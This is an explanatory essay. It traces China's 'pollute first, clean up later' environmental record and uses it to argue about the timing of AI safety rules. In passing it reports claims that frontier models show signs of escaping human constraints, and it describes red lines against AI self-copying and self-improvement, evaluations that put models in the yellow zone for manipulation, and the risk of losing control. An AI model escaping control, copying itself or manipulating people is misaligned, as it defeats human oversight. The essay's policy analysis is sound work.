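# "Pollute first, clean up later" as a warning against delaying AI safety rules

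## What the phrase means and what happened to China's environment

"Pollute first, clean up later" (先污染后治理) is a Chinese expression for industrialising with little environmental control and repairing the damage once the country is richer. Chinese leaders and environmental officials have warned against this approach since the 1970s, but China largely followed it anyway. A more general version, "develop first, govern later" (先发展后治理), applies the same sequence to any industry or technology. Some writers on artificial intelligence cite the slogan when they urge governments to write safety rules while the technology develops, and others make the same argument in different words.

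In the Chinese phrase, 先 means "first," 污染 means "to pollute," 后 means "afterwards," and 治理 means "to treat a problem or bring it under control." Chinese speakers use 治理 both for cleaning a polluted river and for governing a country, which helps the phrase apply to regulation in general as well as pollution. Because the phrase has no subject or tense, a speaker can use it to describe what rich countries did, predict what poor ones will do, or criticize a government for what it is doing now.

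Britain, the usual example, did have rules during its dirty phase, but they did not work. Parliament restricted coal burning in London as early as 1306. *论大气污染控制的立法* (Wen and Song, 1981), a history of air-pollution law, notes that Britain, the United States, France and the Soviet Union all passed such laws between the Industrial Revolution and 1952. Most of those laws failed to stop the air getting worse. In December 1952, a smog killed more than 4,000 Londoners in four days and about 8,000 more people over the next two months, according to *城市空气污染的治理* (Chen and Zhu, 2014). Strict and fairly complete laws came only afterwards.

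Japan is the other standard case. Qu Geping, who ran China's environmental agency from 1987 to 1993, says in the South China Morning Post's *Ex-minister blames China's pollution mess on lack of rule of law* that heavy-metal poisoning killed several hundred people in Japan during the rapid growth of the 1950s and 1960s. In 1970, Japanese legislators removed a clause from the country's basic pollution law calling for environmental protection to be in harmony with economic development, according to Otsuka (2017), *中国の環境汚染による健康影響に対する政策形成過程*, a study of early Chinese policy on pollution and health.

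The phrase works as a criticism for reasons of both cost and health. In *Environmental management in China*, a paper from September 1980, Qu Geping and Li Jinchan conceded that pollution controls raise the capital cost of a new factory, but held that this is still cheaper than removing the pollution after the losses have begun. Later spending also can't help people whom the pollution has already killed. A simple reply is that poor countries cannot afford clean industry and that every rich country polluted first.

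### Rejected in words, followed in practice

China's leaders knew early on that pollution was a problem. Spivey's history of the period, *Pollution Revolution* (2023), opens in May 1970, when Premier Zhou Enlai surprised the managers of a film factory in Baoding by asking where their wastewater went. Two years later, shellfish near the port of Dalian were dying, reportedly from mercury, and Zhou sent Qu, a chemist, to investigate. Qu found industrial waste in every major city along the east coast.

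Saying so required some protection from senior officials, because the orthodox view was that pollution was a problem of capitalism. Around 1975, the geographers who gave the university lecture *必须重视环境保护工作* still taught that the capitalist world blamed industry in order to hide the rot in its own social system. Qu attended the 1972 United Nations environment conference in Stockholm and then represented China at the UN Environment Programme, where foreign scientists told him, "Don't follow our path." He told the story in a 2010 interview that forms the core of the Pulitzer Center's *China* (2015).

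By 1978 the advice had become policy on paper. That year the Communist Party's Central Committee sent its branches a document that, Otsuka reports, warned against the detour of building first and treating the consequences later. Between 1981 and 1983 the State Council, China's cabinet, debated whether getting rich first and cleaning up afterwards was a kind of law of nature. The theorists all voted that it was not. The heads of the industrial departments asked them to name a country that had done otherwise, and nobody could. The State Council still sided with the theorists, and in 1983 it issued a document requiring economic and urban construction to proceed in step with environmental protection. In 2010 Qu said, "We said we shouldn't follow the same path, but we did."

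Ignorance does not explain the gap, because the health ministry had monitored air and water since 1973 and the harm was plain in places. In the drought of 1978–79, the city of Bengbu, on the Huai River, kept its sluice gates shut for 247 days. Sewage and factory waste collected behind them, 40 kilometres of river turned black, and the city cut off drinking water for 42 days. People who drank from the tap reported dizziness, diarrhoea and numb lips, according to river commission records that Otsuka cites.

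The environmental agency itself sometimes argued against strict standards. In 1985 Qu passed on Vice-Premier Li Peng's view that the state was not yet rich enough to set standards very high. Two years later Qu told provincial environmental chiefs that the existing standards were too high and were hurting both construction and environmental management. Otsuka tentatively concludes that this attention to what a poor country could afford helped create a system of growth at the expense of people's health. That seems fair, though Qu's point about management has some merit, because inspectors learn to ignore standards when no factory can meet them.

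Official optimism lasted into the 1990s. In *Environmental Protection in China*, Qu (1992) told a foreign audience that environmental conditions had remained stable through a decade of 9.5 per cent annual growth. The government's bulletin for that year, *1992年中国环境状况公报*, is hard to reconcile with that claim. Suspended particles averaged 403 micrograms per cubic metre in northern cities, and sulphur dioxide emissions rose 3.9 per cent to 16.85 million tonnes. The emission totals left out township industry, the small rural factories that had multiplied since 1984. Qu later attributed the first of three waves of pollution to those factories. The second followed the construction rush after 1992, and the third came with the expansion of steel, cement and petrochemicals in the 2000s.

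In a December 2005 decision on strengthening environmental protection, the State Council (2005) called for an end to "先污染后治理、边治理边破坏", polluting first and treating later, and destroying even while treating. It also acknowledged that environmental problems developed countries had faced in stages over a century had appeared in China together within about twenty years. In early 2013, Qu concluded that China "fell into the same trap again". When President Xi Jinping visited the badly polluted Dianchi Lake in January 2020, he said that China must never again take the old path of polluting first and cleaning up later, implying that it had done so before. The Chinese text is in Shanghai University of Engineering Science's *学习习近平总书记重要讲话精神，迎接党的二十大* (2022), a compilation of his remarks.

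### The three simultaneities

China's main legal tool for avoiding "pollute first, clean up later" is almost as old as the warnings against it. The "three simultaneities" (三同时) require a builder to design, construct and start up pollution controls together with the plant they serve. For a coal-fired power station, the engineers must include a sulphur scrubber in the plans, or the project should not get approval. The contractor must then build the scrubber alongside the boiler, so that the money cannot run out before work on the scrubber begins. The station may not start production until the scrubber can run too.

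The three simultaneities rule appeared in the national environmental regulations of 1973, and the trial Environmental Protection Law of 1979 gave it statutory force. By then, builders also had to submit an environmental impact assessment, a study of the likely damage, before starting work. The permanent law of 1989 kept the rule. Regulations on construction projects followed in 1998, and a separate assessment law that took effect in 2003 extended assessment from single projects to development plans (China Daily, 2006). Article 41 of the revised Environmental Protection Law of 2014 restates the rule with little change.

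On paper, China had a rule for controlling pollution alongside development before its great industrial expansion began, but enforcement was weak, partly because the penalties were too low. In 1980 Qu and Li explained that fines for excess discharge should in principle be slightly higher than the cost of controlling the pollution, so that factories would save money by complying. In 2005 the State Council described the opposite problem, "违法成本低、守法成本高" (breaking the law was cheap and obeying it was expensive). Under the 1998 regulations, a company that started production without finished pollution controls risked a fine of at most 100,000 yuan, about $12,000 at the time, which is a minor operating expense for a large plant. Even a company that had installed its equipment could save money by switching it off, and the 2005 decision listed failure to run treatment facilities properly among the offences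 that inspectors should pursue.

The inspectors also had to work alongside local governments with other priorities. Local officials won promotion by raising output. A factory brought jobs and growth figures, while its smoke often drifted into another district. The State Council admitted that some localities prized GDP over the environment, and proposed to make environmental results count in officials' appraisals and promotions. Qu thought the deeper cause was that "the power is still above the law," with no outside supervision of government.

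Two episodes from the mid-2000s support his view. In early 2005 Pan Yue, deputy head of the environmental agency, halted thirty large projects in thirteen provinces that had begun work without environmental permits. The move was largely symbolic, because the agency could not cancel a project and could impose only small fines. The next year developers began surveying for a huge dam at Tiger Leaping Gorge on the upper Yangtze, again without a permit. Farmers who stood to lose their land pulled up the survey stakes and took some of the surveyors hostage, and 10,000 people demonstrated in a nearby town. According to the Pulitzer Center, Premier Wen Jiabao stepped in and the provincial government promised to stop only after that. The law mattered because it put the developers in the wrong, but it took a revolt and national press coverage to get it enforced.

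The 2014 law addressed both weaknesses. Article 59 lets authorities repeat a fine for each day that a polluter ignores an order to correct a violation, so the total no longer has a fixed limit. Article 26 ties evaluations of local governments and their leaders to environmental targets. The rule had existed for forty-one years before the law set penalties to match it.

### The environmental Kuznets curve

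The industrial departments' challenge, to name one country that had done otherwise, later acquired a theory. The environmental Kuznets curve is the hypothesis that pollution rises with income per person up to a turning point and then falls. It takes its name from the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested in the 1950s that income inequality follows a similar arc. Economists usually write it as

ln(E) = a + b·ln(Y) + c·(ln Y)²

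where E is pollution, Y is income per person, and a, b and c are numbers to estimate from data. The slope of the curve, b + 2c·ln(Y), is roughly the percentage change in pollution that accompanies a one per cent rise in income. When b is positive and c is negative, the slope shrinks as a country grows richer, and it reaches zero at

Y* = exp(−b/2c)

Beyond that income, more growth goes with less pollution. The exponential makes the estimated turning point sensitive to small errors in b and c, which matters to a finance minister who plans to wait for it. With invented values of b = 9 and c = −0.5, the turning point is exp(9), or about $8,100 per person. If c is −0.45 instead, it is exp(10), or about $22,000.

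The best-known estimates come from Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger's *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1995). They used readings from a United Nations network that monitored city air and rivers in several dozen countries, and related each pollutant to national income in the current and preceding years, using a cubic equation rather than the quadratic one above. Sulphur dioxide peaked at an income of about $4,050 per person in 1985 dollars, and smoke at about $6,150. Most of the pollutants they studied peaked before $8,000. Grossman and Krueger thought the strongest link between income and cleaner air was policy, because richer citizens demanded and got stricter rules. They did not consider the pattern inevitable or offer it as a reason to wait.

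Kenneth Arrow and ten colleagues made that point in *Economic Growth, Carrying Capacity, and the Environment* (1995). They argued that where emissions had fallen as incomes rose, the cause was usually local reform such as environmental legislation. The evidence for the curve also came from pollutants that do local, short-term harm, such as sulphur and particles, and did not cover accumulating waste, carbon dioxide, or stocks such as soil and forests. A country might also look cleaner merely because its dirty industries had moved abroad. They worried most about irreversible damage, since higher income later would not restore an ecosystem that had collapsed during growth.

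David Stern criticized the statistics behind the curve in *The Rise and Fall of the Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2004). Many early studies relied heavily on data from rich countries and neglected other differences between countries that vary with income. Stern and Michael Common had earlier estimated the curve for sulphur emissions in 73 countries and found a turning point above $100,000 per person, which is effectively no turning point. Stern also observed that some developing countries were adopting rich-country standards after only a short delay, so they were not waiting to become rich first.

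China's sulphur record supports the critics on the role of policy. The 2005 decision required coal-fired power stations that exceeded the emission limits to fit scrubbers by the end of 2010. Over the next five years the country fitted scrubbers to another 532 gigawatts of coal capacity, bringing the total to 578, and sulphur dioxide emissions fell 14.29 per cent. It also built about 2,000 sewage works, and the standard measure of organic pollution in water fell 12.45 per cent, according to Duan's (2017) lecture on how the curve comes about, *从典型行业排污演变看环境库兹涅茨曲线形成机理*. Higher incomes helped to pay for the equipment, but there is little reason to think pollution would have fallen when it did without the deadline and the building programme.

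The curve also doesn't account for how much pollution a given area of land can withstand. The Shanghai daily Xinmin Evening News (新民晚报) pointed out in *如何画好中国“库兹涅茨曲线”* (2015) that China's emissions per unit of land area had already passed the highest levels ever reached in Germany and Japan.

### The bill and the repairs

Estimates of what the pollution cost vary widely. Pan Yue put it at up to 15 per cent of GDP in 2005. More careful accounting gave lower figures. In *Cost of Pollution in China* (2007), the World Bank and China's environmental agency estimated that air and water pollution cost 2.68 per cent of GDP in 2003 if an early death is valued by lost earnings, and 5.78 per cent if it is valued by what people would pay to reduce the risk of dying. An official Chinese "green GDP" study put the cost at 3.05 per cent for 2004, excluding soil and groundwater. Three to six per cent of GDP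 is a reasonable range for the measured part of the cost, and Pan's number is better read as a political warning.

Air has recovered fastest. In January 2013, fine particles, which are small enough to lodge deep in the lungs, reached more than forty times the recommended level in some northern cities. That September, the State Council issued an action plan with binding targets for the most polluted regions, and authorities cut coal burning, closed old furnaces and took old vehicles off the road. According to official monitoring in 74 large cities, the annual average for fine particles fell from 72 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 42 in 2018. The national average in 2024 was about 29, within China's limit of 35 but still nearly six times the World Health Organization's guideline of 5. Air clears quickly once emissions stop, but people had already breathed the pollution for thirty years,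 and one Chinese planning official warned in 2013 that the damage to their health would only gradually emerge.

Surface water has improved as well. The share of monitored river and lake sections in the three best grades rose by 23.3 percentage points over a decade, to 84.9 per cent, according to ministry figures reported by the state broadcaster CGTN in *China says No to 'polluting first and cleaning up later'* (2023). Lakes have recovered more slowly. Dianchi was at its worst in the 1990s, and years later ChinaFile's *Kunming's Stinky Lake, Beijing's Saving Winds* reported that billions of dollars had been spent on it with little visible result. Its water improved from below Class V, the lowest grade on the national scale, to Class IV between 2015 and 2020, according to Li and Yu (2020), researchers at a State Council institute. Class IV water is fit for industry and boating, but not for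 swimming. Groundwater was in worse condition. In 2012 inspectors rated more than 57 per cent of it "bad" or "extremely bad" across 198 cities, a result quoted in The China Story's *The Environment*.

The limits of cleaning up later are clearest in soil, because heavy metals do not break down. China's first national soil survey, published in 2014, found contamination above the standard at 16.1 per cent of all sampling points and 19.4 per cent of those on farmland. The most common contaminant was cadmium, a metal that rice absorbs readily and that damages the kidneys. Factories now release less of these metals, but what they released in earlier decades is still in the fields. The 2005 decision had already required local authorities to take land out of cultivation if it was too polluted to restore. The government's 2016 soil plan set a target of "safe use" for about 90 per cent of contaminated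 farmland by 2020. Farmers can meet that standard by liming the soil or switching to crops that absorb less cadmium, but both methods leave the cadmium in the ground.

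## The case for making AI safety rules during development

Searches in Chinese and English found no official, scholar or newspaper applying the slogan 先污染后治理 or 先发展后治理 to AI, although they may have missed one. The reasoning behind the slogan is much more common, and several prominent Chinese scientists and officials gave versions of it in 2026 without using either phrase.

The nearest match is *“人工智能污染”来袭，如何应对*, a discussion among three business-school academics that Guangming Daily published in October 2026. They used "AI pollution" (人工智能污染) to mean pollution of the information supply by false or worthless content that people produce with AI and, in a narrower sense, contamination of the models themselves. They concluded that repair will cost far more than prevention. Qu Geping and Li Jinchan reached the same conclusion about factories in 1980.

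"Ethics first" (伦理先行) is the first principle of *关于加强科技伦理治理的意见*, a set of opinions on the ethics of science and technology issued in March 2022 by the general offices of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council. Under this principle, research institutions should deal with problems at their source, focus on prevention, and apply ethical requirements throughout research and development. The opinions list AI, medicine and the life sciences as priorities for ethics legislation, and require institutions doing sensitive work in those fields to set up review committees. Six months earlier, a national expert committee had issued *新一代人工智能伦理规范* (2021), a code with eighteen specific requirements for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI.

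Like the three simultaneities, "ethics first" requires the safeguard to be there from the start of the project. It is harder to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a power station has a scrubber more easily than whether a laboratory has taken ethics into account. China's later diplomatic language is weaker on timing. The Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*, 2023) gives development and security equal weight, which leaves open when the rules should be introduced.

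The full argument for early rules has four claims: harm accumulates while rules are delayed, safety measures added later cost more and work less well, an industry that grows without rules gains the power to resist them, and some harm cannot be undone. Most people who make the argument rely on two or three of these claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Harm that accumulates

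Li Shaobo of the Southern University of Science and Technology explained in the Guangming Daily discussion how AI pollution can compound. Developers train language models largely on text from the internet. As models add their own writing to the internet, including invented facts and references, developers collect it to train later models. Rare information disappears first, so each generation learns from a narrower sample than the last. Researchers call the result model collapse, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* demonstrated it in models trained repeatedly on unfiltered AI output. Li also cited a finding that harmful output rises by 11.2 per cent when false text makes up 0.01 per cent of the training data.

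Whether delay matters much depends on how fast the harm fades. Suppose that each year adds an amount e to the existing stock of harm S, and that a share d of the stock disappears:

S(t+1) = (1 − d)·S(t) + e

If e units of a pollutant are released each year and a fraction d of the stock disappears each year, the stock eventually levels off at e/d. For smoke, d is close to one, so the air clears soon after emissions stop. For cadmium in a rice field, d is close to zero, so each year without a rule permanently adds almost all of e to the soil.

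AI-generated text is probably somewhere between the two. Meng Lu of Wuhan University, another participant, said that the defect came from how the technology works but was not inevitable, because engineers can screen training data and have models check their answers against retrieved documents. That seems right. The *Nature* result is a good reason to train models carefully, but it is weaker evidence that the whole supply of knowledge will decay.

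Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, said in a July 2026 interview with People's Daily, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology, that societies once had decades, or even a century, to absorb a new technology, but that one can now arrive "like a tsunami". He said that two kinds of AI risk, misuse and loss of control, have begun to appear. A third, systemic effects on society, is only starting, he said, because few parts of society yet use AI on a very large scale. He called advance preparation "essential".

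Xue also said that preparation is difficult because legislators have to be rigorous and cautious, so the law tends to trail the technology. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* paper that Xue co-wrote, proposed that governments write the requirements in advance and tie them to capability milestones, so that strict rules take effect automatically if AI advances quickly and relax if it does not. Legislators would then do the slow work before the rules are needed. Someone would still have to choose good milestones years ahead, with little evidence.

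### Safety as an afterthought

Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a leading state-backed research institute. According to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026), he complained that year that companies build their models first and add safety guardrails later, and he wanted China to stop treating safety as an afterthought. His wording is the closest of all the Chinese statements to "develop first, govern later." It also matters that he was writing in *China Cyberspace*, the official magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and much of AI.

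Safety measures might work less well when they are added late, for practical reasons. Weng Chunlu (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, compares outside audits of AI systems with building codes. A code that requires fire escapes makes the builder leave room for them in the drawings. Similarly, a developer who knows that auditors will trace how a system reaches its decisions has a reason to choose a design they can trace. Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, also proposes giving critical systems a physical cut-off that works independently of the software, and keeping a basic offline version of a city's control system to maintain water and power if the main one fails. All of these measures cost less if they are planned from the start.

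Labels on AI-generated content show how hard it is to control content after it has been generated. Chinese rules require labels, but in the fuller text of the Guangming Daily discussion, Meng pointed out that users can delete visible ones, while hidden ones help only if platforms, model developers and detection services cooperate to read them. By then somebody may have rewritten the content, taken a screenshot of it and moved it to another platform. Meng wanted controls on what goes into a model, what comes out and how it spreads, followed by liability. In *人工智能源头治理*, Nie Wei and Ji Yichen (2026) would intervene earlier, by making individual researchers ultimately accountable for risks that originate in the technology.

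There is less evidence for the claim that cleaning up later costs more than prevention. Peng Chenming of the University of International Business and Economics said in the discussion that rebuilding public trust, reliable records and the incentive to do original work would cost far more than prevention. That is plausible, but Peng gave no figures, and Meng acknowledged that cleaning data before training is extremely expensive. The World Bank roughly estimated the cost of pollution in China, but nobody has yet done the same for the damage from AI.

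Late correction does work for some problems. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wants safety built into a system's "genes" and opposes lowering guardrails to protect performance. But in interview excerpts published in February in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he also told a People's Daily commentator that developers can deal with privacy leaks and disinformation by repeatedly attacking, defending, evaluating and upgrading a model. He worries about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every respect. He expects the usual method of teaching a model human values, training it on people's ratings of its answers, to fail there. Zeng's position is therefore narrower than "always build safety in first", and easier to defend. Developers can patch a chatbot that leaks addresses, but it is much less clear that they could patch a system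 that understands its situation better than they do.

### An industry too big to regulate

Factories in China could ignore environmental rules because local officials needed their jobs and output. An AI industry might gain the same protection. More than 600 million people in China use generative AI, and over 30 per cent of the country's larger manufacturers use AI of some kind, according to Gu Yekai's *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”* (2026), a commentary in People's Daily. Withdrawing a widely used model for safety reasons would disrupt hospitals, factories and government offices that had broken no rules, and the longer regulators wait, the more of these organisations would be affected.

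Chinese writers say little about this. Xue comes closest, saying in the Pekingnology translation that society "cannot simply resign itself to being pushed along" by companies that develop large models. He was asserting the public's right to a say, but did not describe how companies would take it away. Meng noted in the Guangming Daily discussion that penalties for small producers of junk content are still out of proportion to what they earn from it, much as the State Council said of polluters in 2005.

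Beijing's record with large technology firms makes this the weakest of the four steps in a Chinese setting. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. A government that can do that to one of the country's most valuable companies is unlikely to be powerless over an AI laboratory. The greater danger is probably that it will not want to act, as happened with the steelworks, because it regards AI as a source of growth and national strength.

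### Harm that nobody can undo

Some harms from AI could be irreversible, and no later spending could repair them. If every harm were repairable, the argument for early rules would depend on cost, and waiting would sometimes be cheaper. Bengio and colleagues warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Their co-authors included Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Xue, so the warning has had eminent Chinese support since 2024. In the People's Daily interview that China Daily excerpted, Zeng said it was better to slow down a little and lay a foundation for safety than to chase quick results that might lead to "an irreversible and perilous situation".

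Weng draws a comparison with the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident and argues that automation removes opportunities for people to intervene. A self-driving car may identify a pedestrian, calculate a path and brake within a tenth of a second, so it acts on a sensor error before anyone can correct it. In financial markets, trading programs can cause enormous losses before anyone understands what is happening. Courts may assign blame later, but that does not undo the failure. Weng also describes an "ethical debt" that one generation leaves to another. Companies are collecting facial data and medical records today, and a more powerful future system may be able to exploit them in ways that the people who provided them could not have foreseen.

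These examples differ in how reversible they are. A car crash can't be undone for its victims, but society can still redesign the car, and exchanges can sometimes cancel trades. In the Guangming Daily discussion, Peng used "irreversible" to mean only that repair would be far more expensive than prevention. Loss of control over a highly capable system is irreversible in the strict sense, because the people who would repair the damage are no longer in charge. There is also less direct evidence for this risk than for the others.

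How much caution the danger justifies depends on how likely one thinks it is. Weng proposes treating the worst scenarios as certain threats and planning for them whatever their statistical probability. That works for designing an emergency shutdown, which has to function if the emergency comes. But using the same rule to decide which systems to allow would mean forbidding nearly everything. Zeng's request to slow down a little is much more modest, and someone who thought the danger fairly unlikely could still accept it.

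### The AI-45° Law

Zhou had made the argument in a more technical form before his complaint in *China Cyberspace*. He proposed the "AI-45° Law" in 2024, and Yang, Lu, Wang and Zhou set it out that December in *Towards AI-45° Law*. The law is a guiding principle rather than an observed regularity.

The idea uses a graph with AI capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. A 45-degree line from the origin represents balanced progress, with each gain in capability matched by an equal gain in safety. A developer may stray from the line for a while, but staying below it for long means that capability has outrun safety, which Zhou considers the field's current state. Staying above it for long would needlessly hold back the technology. "Pollute first, clean up later" would be a path that runs far to the right along the bottom of the graph before turning upwards.

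Two kinds of threshold accompany the graph. Red lines mark outcomes that developers must never allow, such as an AI system escaping human control. Yellow lines are early warnings set well before the red ones, and a developer whose model crosses one has to test it more rigorously and add safeguards. Zhou's laboratory applied the scheme in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Models in the green zone could be used routinely with monitoring, those in the yellow zone needed stronger protection and controlled release, and those in the red zone were to have their development or deployment suspended. None of the models tested had crossed a red line, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. None had reached the yellow zone for cyberattacks. The tests date from July 2025, and today's frontier models are far more capable.

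The graph's weakness is that its two axes have no common unit, so the angle depends on the choice of scale. For example, a new model might score 80 on a capability test where the old one scored 40, while attackers get past its safeguards in 10 per cent of attempts instead of 20. If safety is the percentage of attacks that fail, it has risen by 10 points against a capability gain of 40, and the path climbs at arctan(10/40), or about 14 degrees, which would count as dangerously unbalanced. If one counts doublings instead, capability has doubled once and the attackers' success rate has halved once, which gives exactly 45 degrees, or perfect balance.

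A defender of the law can reply that it works in practice through its thresholds, which need no common unit. Specific tests can assess whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen and how strong the safeguard against it is. This reply justifies the red and yellow lines, but not the 45-degree line as a measure. That line can still remind a laboratory director that safety work should keep pace, but an inspector can't use it to check whether it has. Developers can measure spending on a single scale, and Bengio and colleagues asked companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety. However, a budget share only shows effort, and a laboratory can spend a great deal on safety without becoming safe.

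### The leadership's version

By mid-2026 China's president was making the argument too. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*, a speech to a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026) said that countries needed laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. He called for constantly refining "measures to forestall loss of control", and said China wanted the "fine steed of AI" to gallop with both speed and stability.

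"Forestall" means making the rule before the harm occurs. The phrase that followed it was Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI, according to Arcesati in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments. Arcesati, who follows Chinese technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, doubted that the leadership meant quite what foreign safety researchers mean by loss of control, since "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control or to a preference for domestic technology. In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggested that officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and became more interested as those models approached the frontier.

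Officials and state researchers have mostly presented early rules as helping growth. Gu's commentary in People's Daily also used the horse metaphor, arguing that oversight should follow the horse wherever it runs, without neglect or excessive restraint. Wang Jiangping, a former vice-minister of industry and information technology, told China Youth Daily that strict regulation and fast development were not opposites, in an interview excerpted by China Daily (2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), in *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, wrote of embedding a "safety core" in the "development flywheel". These statements favor governing AI alongside its development, a more relaxed position than Zeng's. Regulators who follow AI as it develops still act after the fact. An April 2026 opinion piece in China Daily even praised Chinese regulation for responding to observable risks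 and leaving hypothetical ones aside, which is hard to reconcile with preventing harm in advance.

In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints. It also raised the possibility that AI could improve itself fast enough to endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, knew of no stronger language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The essay is not a regulation, but it shows officials that they can discuss such risks without seeming eccentric. Qu's generation of environmental officials had to get that protection from Zhou Enlai.

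### The same argument in America

In the autumn of 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, made proposals that parallel the Chinese argument but do not use the pollution slogan. After calling for a slowdown in September, he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers of frontier models would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies, and the government could block a training run that it judged too dangerous. A company with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

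The waiting period is the most distinctive part. Amodei opposes a general pause, so companies would go on developing AI, but they would have to stop briefly when one generation of models starts to speed up development of the next. Xue had warned of the same danger in the Pekingnology translation, saying people must avoid a stage at which AI improves itself without human engineers. Two or three months is long enough to run demanding tests, but probably not to fix a serious fault if they find one, so much would depend on the government's willingness to use its power to block.

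The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September call, which is some evidence against the fear that an industry will use its strength to block rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves and burden smaller rivals. An industry's influence can also make early rules worse if its companies help write them.

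## The case for letting development lead

Legislators who wait will know more about what a technology does, but by then they may find it much harder to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this trade-off, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can alter a technology but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are obvious, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996).

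Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have predicted what it would do to city air. Today everyone knows the effects, but changing a mature technology means changing many others that have come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that there is also a political obstacle, because a technology gains supporters who have an interest in keeping it and resist control.

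Both sides of the AI debate can use Collingridge's argument. Advocates of early rules stress that a technology becomes hard to control later, as happened with China's steelworks, while their opponents stress how little is known early on. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," Collingridge wrote (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, for example, targeted the wrong risk. It required someone to walk ahead of each self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, which held back the technology and did nothing about exhaust fumes.

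A simple calculation shows where the two sides differ. Let p be the chance that a suspected harm is real, H its total cost, q the chance that a rule written today would prevent it, and C the cost of the rule. Acting now pays if

p·q·H > C

Suppose the harm (H) is 100, the cost of the rule (C) is 10, and the chance that the harm occurs without the rule (p) is one half. If the chance that the rule works (q) is also one half, it prevents 25 of harm on average and is worth having. If q is only one in ten, the rule prevents 5 on average, which is less than it costs. Waiting raises q because legislators learn, but some of the harm may have happened by then, and the rule will probably cost more.

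Collingridge's remedy was to choose technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe related advice, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. The AI industry has done the opposite, with its handful of enormous models. Croy objected that this flexibility costs money, and that a developer who can predict nothing can't tell how much of it to pay for. He thought prediction was a matter of degree, since people could forecast the effects of an electric car in 1990 far better than those of a petrol car in 1908. Some effects of AI are also easier to predict than others. Legislators already know a good deal about fraud and fake images, so the dilemma is little reason to delay rules on those.

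Xue Lan treats ignorance about the less familiar dangers as a reason not to wait. In 第一财经's *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026), he said that people know exactly what nuclear weapons do, whereas AI that improves itself might pass a point beyond which nobody can control it. He suggested technical red lines modelled on international nuclear safety standards. Setting a red line takes less foresight than writing a design rule, since a government can forbid a model to copy itself onto outside computers without knowing how the next model will work. The government would still need a test that detects the behaviour in time.

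### What early rules can cost

The European Union's AI Act is the usual example of a law that technology overtook. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a general-purpose system that didn't fit a draft built around particular uses of AI. Jiang Xiaojuan (2025), in *分布式AI治理*, quotes a participant in a discussion among AI legislators as saying ChatGPT had "changed everything". South Korea passed a similar law, and by July 2025 its science ministry was saying it might adjust the timetable.

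Countries that copy a foreign rule can end up with an outdated one. Yao Xu, who runs a centre for AI governance at Fudan University, says this happened with the EU's data protection regulation of 2016, in an interview, *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (Yao, 2026). Other countries took three or four years to write laws based on it, and by the time those laws took effect, Europeans had begun to doubt the original. Yao also says that the EU fell behind in the digital economy from the moment the regulation took effect, but American companies already dominated search and social media by then. Yao adds that the US technology industry grew quickly under Democratic administrations that favoured stronger regulation, which suggests that regulation need not hold an industry back.

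A supporter of early rules can reply that ChatGPT arrived while the AI Act was still a draft, and legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models before the law bound anyone. The episode shows how slowly parliaments work, which is also a reason to start early. The Act can also be amended. In 2025 the Commission proposed loosening its limits on training data, although companies that had already paid to comply won't get their money back. Conditional rules, such as the capability milestones that Bengio and colleagues proposed, would reduce the problem further.

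Another objection is that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If a safety audit costs 5 million yuan, a company with 50 billion yuan in revenue spends 0.01 per cent of it, while a start-up with 20 million yuan in revenue spends 25 per cent. Vice-President JD Vance made much the same charge as David Sacks when he called demands for stronger AI regulation a "Trojan horse", according to China Daily's *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026). Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that in June Anthropic urged laboratories to slow down or pause, days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

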